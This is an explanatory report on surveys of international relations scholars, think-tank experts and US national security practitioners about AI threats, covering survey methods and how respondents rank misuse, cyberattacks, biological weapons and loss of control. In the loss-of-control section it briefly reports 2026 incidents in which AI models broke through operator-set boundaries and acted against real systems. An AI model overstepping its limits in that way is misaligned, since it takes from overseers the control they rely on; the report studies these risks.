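# Surveys of international relations scholars and national security practitioners on AI threats

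## Who has been asked about AI threats, and how?

Surveys on AI threats ask people who work on foreign policy and security how dangerous AI is and which dangers matter most. Pollsters had already asked the researchers who build AI these questions. Since about 2024, think tanks and universities have also asked people who study wars, advise governments on them or prepare to fight them.

One reason to survey these people is that their beliefs can affect what governments do. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive their rivals and their own position, rather than from real clashes of interest. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI. Officials who overrate the technology will rely on it too much, and officials who underrate it will neglect it, whether or not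 their beliefs are true. A survey of officials can therefore be good evidence about how governments will behave even if it is poor evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The respondents fall into three groups. International relations (IR) scholars are academics who teach or study issues that cross national borders, usually in a political science department or a policy school. Foreign policy generalists are the analysts, former diplomats, executives and professors who belong to think tanks or answer their questionnaires, and AI is seldom their specialty. National security practitioners are current or former officials, military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts, and the experts who work closely with them. The groups overlap, since a professor may have served in the Pentagon and may also belong to a think tank.

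### Misuse, conflict between states and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as when a terrorist group uses a model to help make a biological weapon. In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in the United States ran a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that included "adversarial misuse" among its threats, with AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons as examples.

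Conflict between states is a different kind of threat, because the harm can happen without anyone intending it. AI may make war more likely, or make a limited war harder to contain. For example, if two armies in a crisis both rely on software that picks targets within seconds, commanders on each side may feel they have to fire before they understand what is happening. Escalation is the growth of a crisis or limited conflict into a larger one.

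Loss of control means AI systems acting outside effective human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke through the boundaries their operators had set and took actions against real computer systems. Their survey closed on July 15, before the earliest disclosure they cite, which dates from July 21.

Surveys use "loss of control" to mean different things. IST asked for the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years. Its list of threats also included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which could happen without any machine disobeying. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, use the phrase for autonomous systems in military hands, which most readily suggests a weapon that no longer obeys. A percentage for "loss of control" means little unless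 the reader knows which of these respondents were asked about.

The three threats also overlap. For example, a government that uses AI to shut down a rival's power grid is misusing AI and may be starting a war.

### Survey designs

The most ambitious design is to try to survey every member of a profession. The results can estimate what share of the profession holds a view, provided that the people who reply resemble those who do not. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, does this for IR scholars in the United States. According to TRIP's *Snap Poll Methodology*, coders search university websites, CVs and LinkedIn to list everyone who qualifies, then remove people who have retired, died or left academia. The list also gives TRIP the gender and rank of the people who did not answer, so it can publish how far its respondents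 differ from the profession.

A convenience sample consists of people the organisers could reach, often through their own contacts. Organisers often extend it by snowball recruitment, asking respondents to suggest others. They can use such a sample to estimate the range of opinion among similar people and learn their reasons, but not to estimate what share of a profession holds a view. There is little alternative when surveying small, busy or secretive professions. For example, there is no public list of intelligence analysts to sample from.

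In a yearly panel, researchers ask the same group of experts much the same questions each year, so they can estimate how opinion changes. In a strict panel, the same individuals answer every time. Think tanks tend to run a looser version that repeats the questions with a somewhat different group, so part of any change in the results may come from who replied that year.

In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. This can estimate where the group's judgement settles and how much disagreement remains. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 272 international AI experts ranked risks from AI. None of the five security surveys in the table below uses this method.

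### The surveys on the security side

TRIP's snap polls are short questionnaires on current events, run two or three times a year. The latest poll, described in *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), got answers from 949 of the 6,088 scholars contacted, or 15.6 percent. Women made up 30 percent of respondents and 34 percent of the profession. The response rate was similar in other recent polls, at 13.3 percent in *Snap Poll 18 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Gillooly and colleagues, 2023), 14.2 percent in *Snap Poll 19 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) and 13.6 percent in *Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025).

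None of those four polls had a question about AI. Their questions were about current events, including Ukraine, Gaza, tariffs, Donald Trump's first hundred days back in office and the Iran war. These polls therefore provide no data on AI threats, although their design is the best suited to representing the whole profession. TRIP's list of topics that qualify someone as an IR scholar includes foreign aid and international law but has no heading for technology. A specialist on AI and war who took the March 2026 poll would have had to choose "International/Global Security" or "Other" as a research area. TRIP also runs a longer questionnaire. Its *Faculty Survey Methodology* describes a survey that has gone out every two to five years since 2004 and covers scholars in more than two dozen countries, with local partners adapting the wording.

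Jones, Lynch and Telhami recently added questions about AI to their regular survey of Middle East scholars, but these were about AI in the classroom, not AI threats.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank with a large membership, runs two relevant surveys. In one, the *Preventive Priorities Survey*, American foreign policy experts rate possible conflicts each year by how likely they are and how much they would harm US interests. Because the experts rate events, AI can appear as part of one, such as a cyberattack, but hardly as a danger in its own right.

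CFR's other survey, which Brandt and Segal published in July 2026, is entirely about AI. Its questions are mainly about who will be able to build the most advanced systems in 2035 and whether governments will agree on rules for them; the risks of military AI are one topic among several. CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section and 119 stopped after the first two.

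The label "foreign policy experts" fits this group only loosely. Among the roughly 230 who gave their background, 28 percent named international relations or security studies as their main field, and 17 percent named AI or computer science research. A third worked in the general private sector, 10 percent in AI labs or AI infrastructure, and only 11 percent in think tanks. About 84 percent lived in North America, and 41 percent were 65 or older. On a five-point scale, 73 percent rated their familiarity with international relations in the top two points, and 39 percent did so for AI. Comparisons between this sample and AI researchers are slightly blurred because some of the respondents are AI researchers.

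The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, polls "geostrategists and foresight practitioners" every year about the coming decade. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth edition, which had 447 respondents from 72 countries. About half were US citizens, more than a fifth were European, and just under a fifth came from the Global South. Roughly three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. The survey asks a few questions about AI among many on other topics, including Taiwan, NATO and nuclear proliferation. It is useful for comparing AI with other worries but gives little detail about AI itself.

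| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Recruitment | Length or format | Organiser, and outside funder where named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP Snap Poll 24: Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues | March 3–5, 2026 | 949 IR scholars in the US, of 6,088 contacted | Attempt to reach the whole profession | 9 questions on the Iran war, 12 on the respondent; none on AI | TRIP; Carnegie Corporation of New York |
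| Preventive Priorities Survey: Council on Foreign Relations | Yearly; latest edition covers 2026 | American foreign policy experts | Yearly expert poll | Ratings of conflicts by likelihood and harm | CFR |
| CFR survey on AI and global order: Brandt and Segal | April 30–June 16, 2026 | 362, of whom 237 answered every section | Email to members of CFR and the Council of Councils | Scales from 0 to 100, then policy questions | CFR |
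| Global Foresight survey: Aylward and colleagues | November–December 2025 | 447, from 72 countries | Yearly poll of strategists and foresight specialists | Forecasts for the next ten years | Atlantic Council |
| IST survey: Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April 30–July 15, 2026 | 111, of 350 invited | Professional networks, then snowball recruitment | More than 70 questions, 30–50 minutes | IST; Future of Life Institute |

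### The practitioners in the IST survey

The IST survey covers AI threats in far more detail than the others. IST invited 350 people and offered each $150 to complete the questionnaire; 111 did, just under a third. Sixteen of them answered in an interview instead of online. Everyone answered the sections on general risks, warfare and policy, but only people with the relevant expertise received the sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. The number of answers behind a percentage therefore varies from question to question.

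Of the 111 people in the sample, 87 percent serve or have served in the US government. Their median length of service is ten years, nearly a quarter of them have 20 years or more, and one has 42. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the Department of Defense, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President (which includes the National Security Council staff) and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. The sample includes former under secretaries and retired generals.

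Some 93 percent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI risks or opportunities as part of their job. Technology or technology policy was the most common field of expertise, at 55 percent, compared with 35 percent for defence and 16 percent for intelligence. The sample looks like a cross-section of the people in the US national security establishment who work on AI, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it a cross-section of the establishment as a whole, which is a much larger group. The sample is also entirely American.

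The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. This nonprofit campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and hosts the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey's project page, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *AI Risk Barometer*, also names the funder as a partner and lists a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects the project set out to study. IST developed the questions with outside advisers and the Forecasting Research Institute, two of whose staff are co-authors, and states that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

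### Surveys in Europe and Asia

Institutes elsewhere poll security experts on a similar scale, but about threats in general rather than AI in particular. The largest European effort is Global Risks to the EU, which the European University Institute in Florence launched in 2025 with several partners, including the EU's own security think tank, EUISS. At the end of 2024, close to 400 experts from the partners' networks, nearly 60 percent of them with doctorates, rated 30 predefined risks by likelihood and impact. The partners repeated the survey for 2026, and EUISS describes it as yearly. In France, the defence ministry's research institute, IRSEM (2026), surveyed experts about threats up to 2030. It based its closed questions on the strategic priorities of the EU, its member states and NATO, and included open fields for comment. IRSEM warns against reading the results as a prediction.

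The Asian counterpart is the State of Southeast Asia survey from ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. Its *2026 Survey Report* (2026) covers 2,008 people from five kinds of workplace, including universities and think tanks. ISEAS used purposive sampling, selecting people who met criteria for nationality, education, affiliation and age, and then screened them on their knowledge of the regional bloc ASEAN. The 43 questions took 20 to 35 minutes, and the poll ran from January 5 to February 20, according to The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN criticised as too slow in Thai-Cambodia border crisis* (2026). Because the respondents include business people and officials, the survey is closer to a poll of educated elites than of security specialists.

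### Rankings, probabilities and definitions

Several of the IST figures are top-three shares, meaning the percentage of respondents who ranked an item among their top three choices. A low share does not show that respondents think an item is harmless, because someone who worries about six things can still name only three. IST also asked for probabilities, and asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of advanced AI arriving.

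Question format can change the impression a survey leaves. In spring 2025, Peterson and colleagues asked half of the IR scholars in their survey whether China would use military force against Taiwan within a year, and 5 percent said yes. The other half rated the likelihood on a 100-point slider, and their average was 30. The two results are compatible, since someone who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance of happening will normally answer no when asked whether it will happen.

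Definitions matter in the same way for questions about future AI. In the Atlantic Council survey, Aylward and colleagues asked about artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". IST distinguished "AGI-like" systems, at human level in all domains, from "ASI-like" systems, well above that level. Only the IST survey therefore gave respondents a way to say that they expect AI to equal people soon but surpass them much later.

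## How do foreign policy experts rank AI against other dangers?

Foreign policy experts assess AI alongside wars, nuclear weapons and other long-standing worries in two yearly polls. In CFR's Preventive Priorities Survey, experts put an AI-enabled cyberattack in the top tier of dangers to the United States for 2026, though behind the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza. In the Atlantic Council's survey about the next ten years, more than half of respondents expect AI to do the world more good than harm. These results are compatible because CFR asked about one hostile use of AI, while the Atlantic Council asked about its overall effects.

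### How the Preventive Priorities Survey sorts dangers

CFR chooses the dangers before experts rate them. According to Stares's *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (2025), staff asked for suggestions on social media in October 2025, and CFR's regional specialists narrowed these to thirty "contingencies", specific events they considered plausible in 2026 and potentially harmful to US interests. In November, CFR sent the list to about 15,000 officials, foreign policy experts and academics. About 620 (4 percent) replied, well below the 13 to 16 percent response rate that TRIP gets from IR scholars.

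The experts estimated how likely each contingency was and how much it would affect US interests. High likelihood means an event is probable or highly likely within the year, moderate means it has an even chance, and low means it is improbable or highly unlikely. High impact means the event directly threatens the US homeland, a treaty ally or a vital strategic interest, and so would probably trigger a US military response. Moderate impact covers indirect threats to the homeland and events in strategically important countries that are not treaty allies. Low impact covers events in countries of limited strategic importance to the United States, even if many people there could suffer.

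CFR then scores the answers and places each contingency on a grid of likelihood against impact. Its position on the grid decides its tier. The thirty contingencies for 2026 fell into six of the nine cells:

| Likelihood | Impact | Tier | Number of contingencies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | I | 5 | Intensified Russia–Ukraine war; political violence in the US |
| Moderate | High | I | 5 | AI-enabled cyberattack; Taiwan Strait crisis |
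| High | Low | II | 3 | Escalation of Sudan's civil war |
| Moderate | Moderate | II | 5 | Renewed conflict between India and Pakistan |
| Low | High | II | 2 | Armed confrontation in the South China Sea |
| Moderate | Low | III | 10 | Violence in Myanmar; insurgency in Mozambique |

The tiers measure danger to the United States rather than to people in general. The experts thought escalation in Sudan was the most likely of the thirty events, but it is in Tier II because Sudan matters little to US strategy. An AI danger that mainly affected poor countries would rank lower for the same reason.

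The likelihood scale is also coarse. An expert who sees a 25 percent chance of something has to choose between "improbable" and "an even chance". Twenty-eight of the thirty contingencies came out as moderately or highly likely. If those labels were literal forecasts, 2026 would be an extraordinary year. The cyberattack's "moderate" rating is more useful for comparing it with other items on the list than as a 50 percent prediction.

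### The cyberattack item

The one contingency that mentions AI is a "highly disruptive, artificial intelligence–enabled cyberattack on U.S. critical infrastructure" by a state or nonstate entity. It received the same rating as a crisis over Taiwan, clashes between Russia and NATO, renewed conflict between Iran and Israel, and a confrontation with North Korea. CFR's definition of high impact implies that such an attack would probably bring a US military response.

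Experts still seem to distinguish some cyberattacks from armed force. In spring 2025, Peterson and colleagues asked IR scholars what the United States should do if China used force against Taiwan, allowing more than one answer. Half chose cyberattacks on Chinese forces, while 12 percent chose direct military operations against the same forces. The CFR item is probably considered severe because of its target, since losing power or water would affect millions of civilians.

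*Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions*, the Council on Foreign Relations' press release for the survey, ranks five contingencies above the cyberattack: the West Bank, Gaza, Ukraine, US strikes in Venezuela, and political violence in the United States. The cyberattack appears later, among further warnings.

Stares lists a cyberattack on the United States among the contingencies that were in Tier I in 2025 and kept a comparable rank in 2026. It was not the leading concern in 2024 or 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the top concern in the 2024 survey was domestic terrorism and political violence, particularly around the presidential election. The top concerns in the 2025 survey were Gaza, Ukraine, the West Bank, the US–Mexico border, and hostilities between Iran and Israel.

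Cyberattacks also ranked high long before generative AI reached the public. In its summary of the 2019 edition, CFR noted that threats to the homeland, including cyberattacks, had consistently been top-tier concerns. The mention of AI may therefore add little to the rating, since an expert who pictures a week without electricity will rate the impact as high whatever software the attackers used.

CFR could measure how much the AI wording matters by showing it to only half of the experts. Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues ran a similar experiment on IR scholars in their July 2024 poll. They asked half how likely Russia was to "use" nuclear weapons in Ukraine within two years, and the other half how likely it was to "detonate" them. With "use", 41 percent of scholars put the chance at 20 percent or higher, compared with 33 percent with "detonate". Since changing one verb made that much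 difference, the two words about AI could too.

The CFR item describes misuse, in which a government or group chooses to attack with AI. None of the thirty contingencies has an AI system causing harm on its own, and a system that attacked a power grid without instructions would fit awkwardly under "a state or nonstate entity". Stares explains that CFR leaves out broad trends such as global warming, demographic change and technological developments because they are too difficult to judge over a short period, although he thinks they could easily trigger violent conflict. AI is therefore missing as a danger in its own right because of CFR's rules for the list, and its absence doesn't show what the 620 experts think.

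### The Atlantic Council's question about AI as a whole

The Atlantic Council does ask about AI in general, namely whether it will have a positive or negative effect, on balance, on global affairs over the next ten years. In *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024), 51 percent of respondents expected a somewhat or very positive effect. The share was 58 percent in *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) and 56 percent in the most recent edition.

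| Edition | Fieldwork | Respondents | US citizens | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome to 2034 | November 2023 | 288 | 60% | 51% | 38% |
| Welcome to 2035 | November–December 2024 | 357 | Just under 55% | 58% | 29% |
| Welcome to 2036 | November 14–December 5, 2025 | 447 | 52% | 56% | 32% |

The 29 percent is calculated from the latest edition, in which Aylward and colleagues report a negative share of 32 percent, up three points in a year. They present the rise as a sign of growing concern, but chance could easily produce changes of two or three points even in random samples of this size, and these samples are not random. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* describes the respondents as experts from the organisation's own network, and their mix of nationalities varies from year to year. The latest group included 231 Americans and one Chinese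 citizen. Opinion probably became somewhat more favourable between 2023 and 2024 and then stayed about level.

Age makes a much larger difference than survey year. In the 2023 fieldwork, respondents over fifty expected good effects by 56 percent to 33, while those under fifty expected bad effects by 52 percent to 39. About two-thirds of that sample were over fifty, and the overall split was 51 percent positive to 38 percent negative. With equal numbers on each side of fifty, it would have been about 48 to 43. The latest sample was even older.

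Views in 2023 also differed by gender and occupation. Men were favourable towards AI by 53 percent to 36, while women split evenly at 44 percent each. People in the private sector were much more positive than everyone else, and no other occupational group large enough to analyse had a clear positive majority. An organisation that polled only younger officials and academics could easily have reported that foreign policy experts are pessimistic about AI.

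Aylward and colleagues suggest that younger people may see the dangers of new technology more readily, or may worry more about their own jobs, but say the data are inconclusive. They also take it as a sign of concern that 24 percent of younger respondents, compared with 9 percent of older ones, expected international cooperation to grow most in technology governance. This is weaker evidence, because someone might choose that answer out of hope for regulation.

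Someone who says AI's overall effect will be positive may also think AI is very dangerous. For example, a respondent might expect large gains in medicine and economic growth along with a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, and still answer "positive". The question measures the net effect people expect, and the answer is little evidence of how bad they think the worst outcomes could be.

Still, the optimism about AI stands out because the same respondents are gloomy about most other things. In the latest edition, 63 percent expected the world to be worse off in ten years. About 70 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, 85 percent expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons, and more than 40 percent expected another world war. Nor are they optimistic about new technology in general. In the 2023 fieldwork, 81 percent expected social media to have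 a negative effect on global affairs. Aylward and colleagues think opinion on AI could follow the same path as the technology matures, and note that their experts are more optimistic about AI than the American public.

### Expectations of AGI and job losses

Respondents are relaxed about AI even though many expect it to become very capable. In the latest edition, 58 percent thought the world would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. The Atlantic Council's own technology staff disagreed with each other about this. Graham Brookie, who leads its technology programmes, called general AI highly likely, while his colleague Emerson Brooking expected progress to hit something like a ceiling soon.

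Respondents to the AGI question were forecasting capability, so the 58 percent does not measure fear. The two majorities add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of the sample must expect both AGI and a good outcome, and the true figure is probably much higher.

The Atlantic Council comes closest to ranking AI against other dangers when it asks respondents to choose the biggest threat to global prosperity over the next ten years. The share choosing job losses and economic disruption caused by advances in technology such as AI rose from 6 percent in late 2024 to 14 percent in late 2025. Unlike the changes in answers about AI's overall effect, this rise is too large to be ordinary sampling error, although a change in who responded could explain part of it. Other answers in the poll changed even more. For example, the share expecting someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell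 from 48 percent to 22 percent over the same period.

Even after the rise, most respondents chose threats other than job losses. In late 2023, 37 percent chose climate change and 25 percent chose war between major powers. In late 2024, 28 percent chose war between major powers. Each respondent could choose only one threat, so the 14 percent excludes everyone who considers AI the second-biggest. It also excludes people who fear other harms from AI. A respondent who thinks AI could start a war between the United States and China would presumably choose war, and would not be counted as concerned about AI.

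### What IR scholars have been asked

TRIP's polls of IR scholars in July 2023, July 2024, May 2025 and March 2026 had no question about AI, and its other polls since 2022 each had a single main subject. *Snap Poll 17* (2022) covered Russia's invasion of Ukraine, *Snap Poll 20 Report* (2024) and *Snap Poll 21 Report* (2024) covered the US presidential election, and *Snap Poll 23 Report* (2025) covered the conflict between Iran and Israel.

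In the July 2024 poll, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues asked scholars how important nine foreign policy issues were to them in the coming presidential election. The list did not include AI or any other technology. Climate change came first, with 53 percent calling it extremely important, followed by the conflicts in Ukraine (46 percent), Gaza (31 percent), and Taiwan or the South China Sea (22 percent). Global public health, immigration, trade, and economic and military aid each drew between 13 and 18 percent. Terrorism came last at 5 percent, and 24 percent of scholars said it was not important at all.

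The low score for terrorism may be relevant to AI, because terrorists using AI to build weapons is a standard example of misuse. Scholars who attach little importance to terrorism might find that example less alarming than people who work in counterterrorism do. This is a guess, since a scholar could consider terrorism a minor issue in the 2024 election and still think that AI will make terrorists far more dangerous.

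TRIP's questions about war are a useful baseline for future questions about AI. In May 2025, scholars rated the likelihood of a war between the United States and China over the next decade at 29 out of 100 on average, and of a war between the United States and Russia at 20. If TRIP added a similar question about a catastrophe involving AI, the answers would show directly how scholars compare the danger of AI with that of war. An international comparison would also be feasible, since Milner, Peterson and colleagues (2020) contacted IR scholars in 17 countries for the *Future of the International Order Survey (FIOS)*.

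### How far the list decides the answer

Polls of foreign policy experts have presented AI almost only as something that makes another danger worse, so the experts could hardly have rated it any other way. They rated it as a serious danger when it was tied to attacks on infrastructure and a secondary one when it was tied to the economy. Cyberattacks were already a top concern before CFR's list mentioned AI, and people worried about unemployment long before they blamed chatbots for it.

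A wording change in the Atlantic Council's polling shows how much the answer options can matter. In late 2022, 3 percent of respondents expected an "other state or a non-state actor" to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. A year later, the list named terrorist groups explicitly, and 20 percent chose them. Aylward and colleagues accept that the new wording may explain some of the increase. Experts had presumably heard of nuclear terrorism in 2022, but far more selected it once it was listed separately. Neither CFR's 2026 list nor TRIP's list of election issues has a separate option for loss of control of an AI system, and far more experts could select it if it were added.

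Open questions avoid this problem, and the evidence from them points towards low concern about AI. CFR let its experts add conflicts missing from its list of thirty. Stares lists six that several people proposed: clashes in the Arctic, between Armenia and Azerbaijan, between Cambodia and Thailand, and between China and Japan, along with civil war in Colombia and violence in the western Balkans. None involves AI, which suggests that few of the experts readily thought of AI as a cause of conflict in November 2025. This is weaker evidence about loss of control, because CFR asked for conflict-related concerns, and an expert worried about AI could have thought the cyberattack item already covered it.

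Foreign policy specialists can name dangers from AI beyond cyberattacks and unemployment when they have more freedom in what to list. For *Global Foresight 2036*, the Atlantic Council asked its younger staff to identify developments that were getting little attention but could have major effects. One of their six choices was cultural erasure driven by AI, which is not on CFR's list. Because the staff were looking for neglected subjects, their choice does not show that they consider it a leading threat.

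The Institute for Security and Technology's survey lists many more AI threats, but it mainly compares them with one another. A direct test would list an AI system escaping human control alongside a war over Taiwan and ask experts to rate both on the same scales for likelihood and impact. CFR could add such an item to its grid if it described a specific event within the coming year.

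## Which AI threats do practitioners put first?

National security practitioners put misuse first among AI threats. IST asked its 111 respondents to rank the three most serious threats from AI to US national security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 72 percent included "adversarial misuse" among their three.

| Threat from AI to US national security | Top-three share |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
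| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |
| AI's power of inference | 6% |

The figure for inference comes from *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). All other items on IST's list were below 39 percent.

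The misuse item is so broad that someone worried about an engineered pandemic and someone worried about power cuts could both choose it. If IST had listed biological and cyber weapons separately, each would probably have drawn a lower share, and disinformation might have come first. But disinformation is usually a form of misuse too, because someone has to decide to spread it. The top two shares add up to 123 percent, so for at least 23 percent of respondents, two of their three choices were about people using AI to do harm.

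The two threats that tied at 39 percent, vulnerabilities in AI systems and ceding agency, differ in whether they involve an attacker. An attacker could exploit a vulnerability by feeding a military system doctored images so that it misidentifies a ship. Ceding agency can do harm without one. If analysts let AI draft their assessments for ten years, their organization may end up with nobody who can tell when a draft is wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention experts who warned of "cognitive debt" as people hand their judgement to AI. Thirty-nine percent is a high share for a threat with no adversary, given that many respondents have spent their careers dealing with adversaries.

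Although 87 percent of respondents said AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, hardly any ranked this among the top three threats. A model might, for example, locate a military unit by combining soldiers' social media posts with shipping notices. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a mismatch between the two survey answers and suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain it. A simpler explanation is that respondents had only three choices and that such inference also helps American intelligence agencies. In a separate question, 73 percent named intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could benefit most from AI.

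Some respondents raised other kinds of threats in their written answers. One suggested that the US-China contest to build the best models could matter less than whose models other countries' governments and armies come to depend on.

### Top-three shares and average scores

A top-three share counts first and third place equally. IST also calculates an average score that gives more weight to higher places. A threat gets three points from each respondent who ranks it first, two for second, one for third, and zero otherwise. Its score is the average across all respondents, so it can range from 0 to 3.

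The two measures can put threats in opposite orders. In this invented example, ten people rank their top three threats from a longer list:

| Invented threat | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Not ranked | Top-three share | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% | (5 × 3) ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Threat B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 70% | (1 × 2 + 6 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8 |

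Threat B has the higher share because more people mention it, but Threat A has almost twice the score because half the group considers it the worst threat.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use top-three shares for the overall ranking and average scores for military risks. The overall ranking therefore shows which worries are most common, but not which threat most people consider the worst. Misuse's average score could be anywhere from 0.72, if everyone who chose it put it third, to 2.16, if they all put it first. The range for disinformation is 0.51 to 1.53. Misuse probably leads on both measures, since disinformation could overtake it only if those who chose disinformation ranked it much higher on average. The tie at 39 percent is less informative, because ceding agency and vulnerabilities would have very different average scores if most people who chose ceding agency put it first and most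 who chose vulnerabilities put them third.

IST also showed the options to everyone in the same order, and people tend to favour options near the top of a list. The order probably doesn't explain the 21-point lead for misuse, but it could easily have created or hidden a difference between the two tied threats.

### Cyberattacks

Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered the section on cyber risks. They rated five ways in which AI could help attackers:

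| Use of AI by attackers | What it involves | Rated "critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit discovery and vulnerability weaponization | Finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks | 52% |
| Social engineering | Tricking people, for example into revealing a password | 35% |
| Reconnaissance | Studying a target before attacking it | 25% |
| Novel attack techniques | Attacking in ways that defenders have not seen before | 23% |
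| Content analysis for threat automation | Processing material automatically to support attacks | 10% |

Another 38 percent rated exploit discovery a high risk, so 90 percent put it in the top two categories. The survey's timing may have contributed to these high ratings. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that the survey opened right after the appearance of Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

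Content analysis came last. This surprised Ritika Verma, who led the work on the data, because AI models are very good at it and attackers already use them for it. But respondents were rating how dangerous each use is, not how common it is. Attackers might sort through stolen documents with AI every day and still do less damage than they would with one new way into a power company's network.

About 92 percent of these respondents said that today's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can discover software vulnerabilities by themselves, and 82 percent said that agents can match human experts on specific cyber tasks. Although 85 percent wanted oversight in place before AI reaches such capabilities, by the respondents' own assessment it is already too late for that in some cases.

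Most respondents expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, with attackers gaining more at first. In the near term, 57 percent expected the balance to tilt towards attackers. Over five years, 81 percent thought all the defensive capabilities IST listed were very likely to improve. These answers are compatible because attackers can often use a discovery sooner. If AI finds a flaw in a common program, an attacker can exploit it immediately, while defenders have to write a fix and install it on every affected machine. When respondents ranked the main challenges from AI-driven attacks, 70 percent put attacks too fast for defenders to answer in their top three, 68 percent included the lower barrier for unskilled attackers, and 57 percent included the number of attacks.

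Security managers in industry also see AI speeding up both attackers and defenders. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,500 security leaders by the cybersecurity company Darktrace, in which 96 percent agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The survey also found that attackers are using AI to launch new kinds of attack in overwhelming numbers. Darktrace sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers believe both findings.

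### Weak security and new attacks

In their written answers, most of the cyber respondents expected AI to make familiar attacks faster and more numerous, and few expected wholly new ones. One wrote that AI systems would be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". Respondents worried less about large companies with good security teams than about water utilities, rural power companies and town governments, which provide essential services with few security staff. A minority seems to take new methods more seriously, since 23 percent called novel attack techniques a critical risk.

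Recent attacks offer some support for both positions. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, describes two cases from industry reports. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The attacker got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check, so basic precautions would probably have stopped much of the attack. In June 2026, another attacker had AI agents look for new techniques in security research and test malicious code against security products. Strong passwords offer much less protection against code designed to evade detection.

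The disagreement partly depends on what exploit discovery means. Attackers can use AI to turn published flaws into working attacks before slow organisations install the fixes. Better basic security would prevent many of these attacks. Attackers can also use AI to find unknown flaws that have no fix yet. IST combined both uses in one item, so the 52 percent who called it a critical risk could agree with either side.

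Several respondents thought weak security would also make other AI dangers worse. Intruders could steal weapons designs or an AI model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and loss of control could become more likely. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, attributes this view to the surveyed experts in general, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attribute it to only a few.

Of the cyber respondents, 93 percent wanted some regulatory standard, but they disagreed about its form. Federal minimum rules combined with industry-specific rules were the choice of 36 percent, while 31 percent preferred industry-specific rules alone and 26 percent preferred mandatory federal requirements across all industries. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the full 93 percent as supporting mandatory regulation, but the survey report uses the word "mandatory" only for the option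 that 26 percent chose.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Only 25 people, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction, answered the section on biological and chemical weapons. Thirteen (52 percent) said AI favours offence, meaning that it improves defences more slowly than it removes barriers to making these weapons. Three said it favours defence, six expected the two to stay roughly in balance, and three were unsure.

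Most also thought the danger was close. A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. Only 12 percent thought it was unlikely ever to do so. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a contributor to the IST report, said that 70 percent believed AI already increases the risk and 33 percent expected it to within two to three years, but the 70 percent is the sum of both groups.

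According to Mauro, Hopkins also told the event that these respondents agree about the risk more than do the people she usually talks to who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is her impression from conversations, and nobody has put the IST questions to a comparable group of biologists. If the difference is real, one possible explanation is that security specialists know more about who wants such weapons. Another is that they underestimate how hard the laboratory work is.

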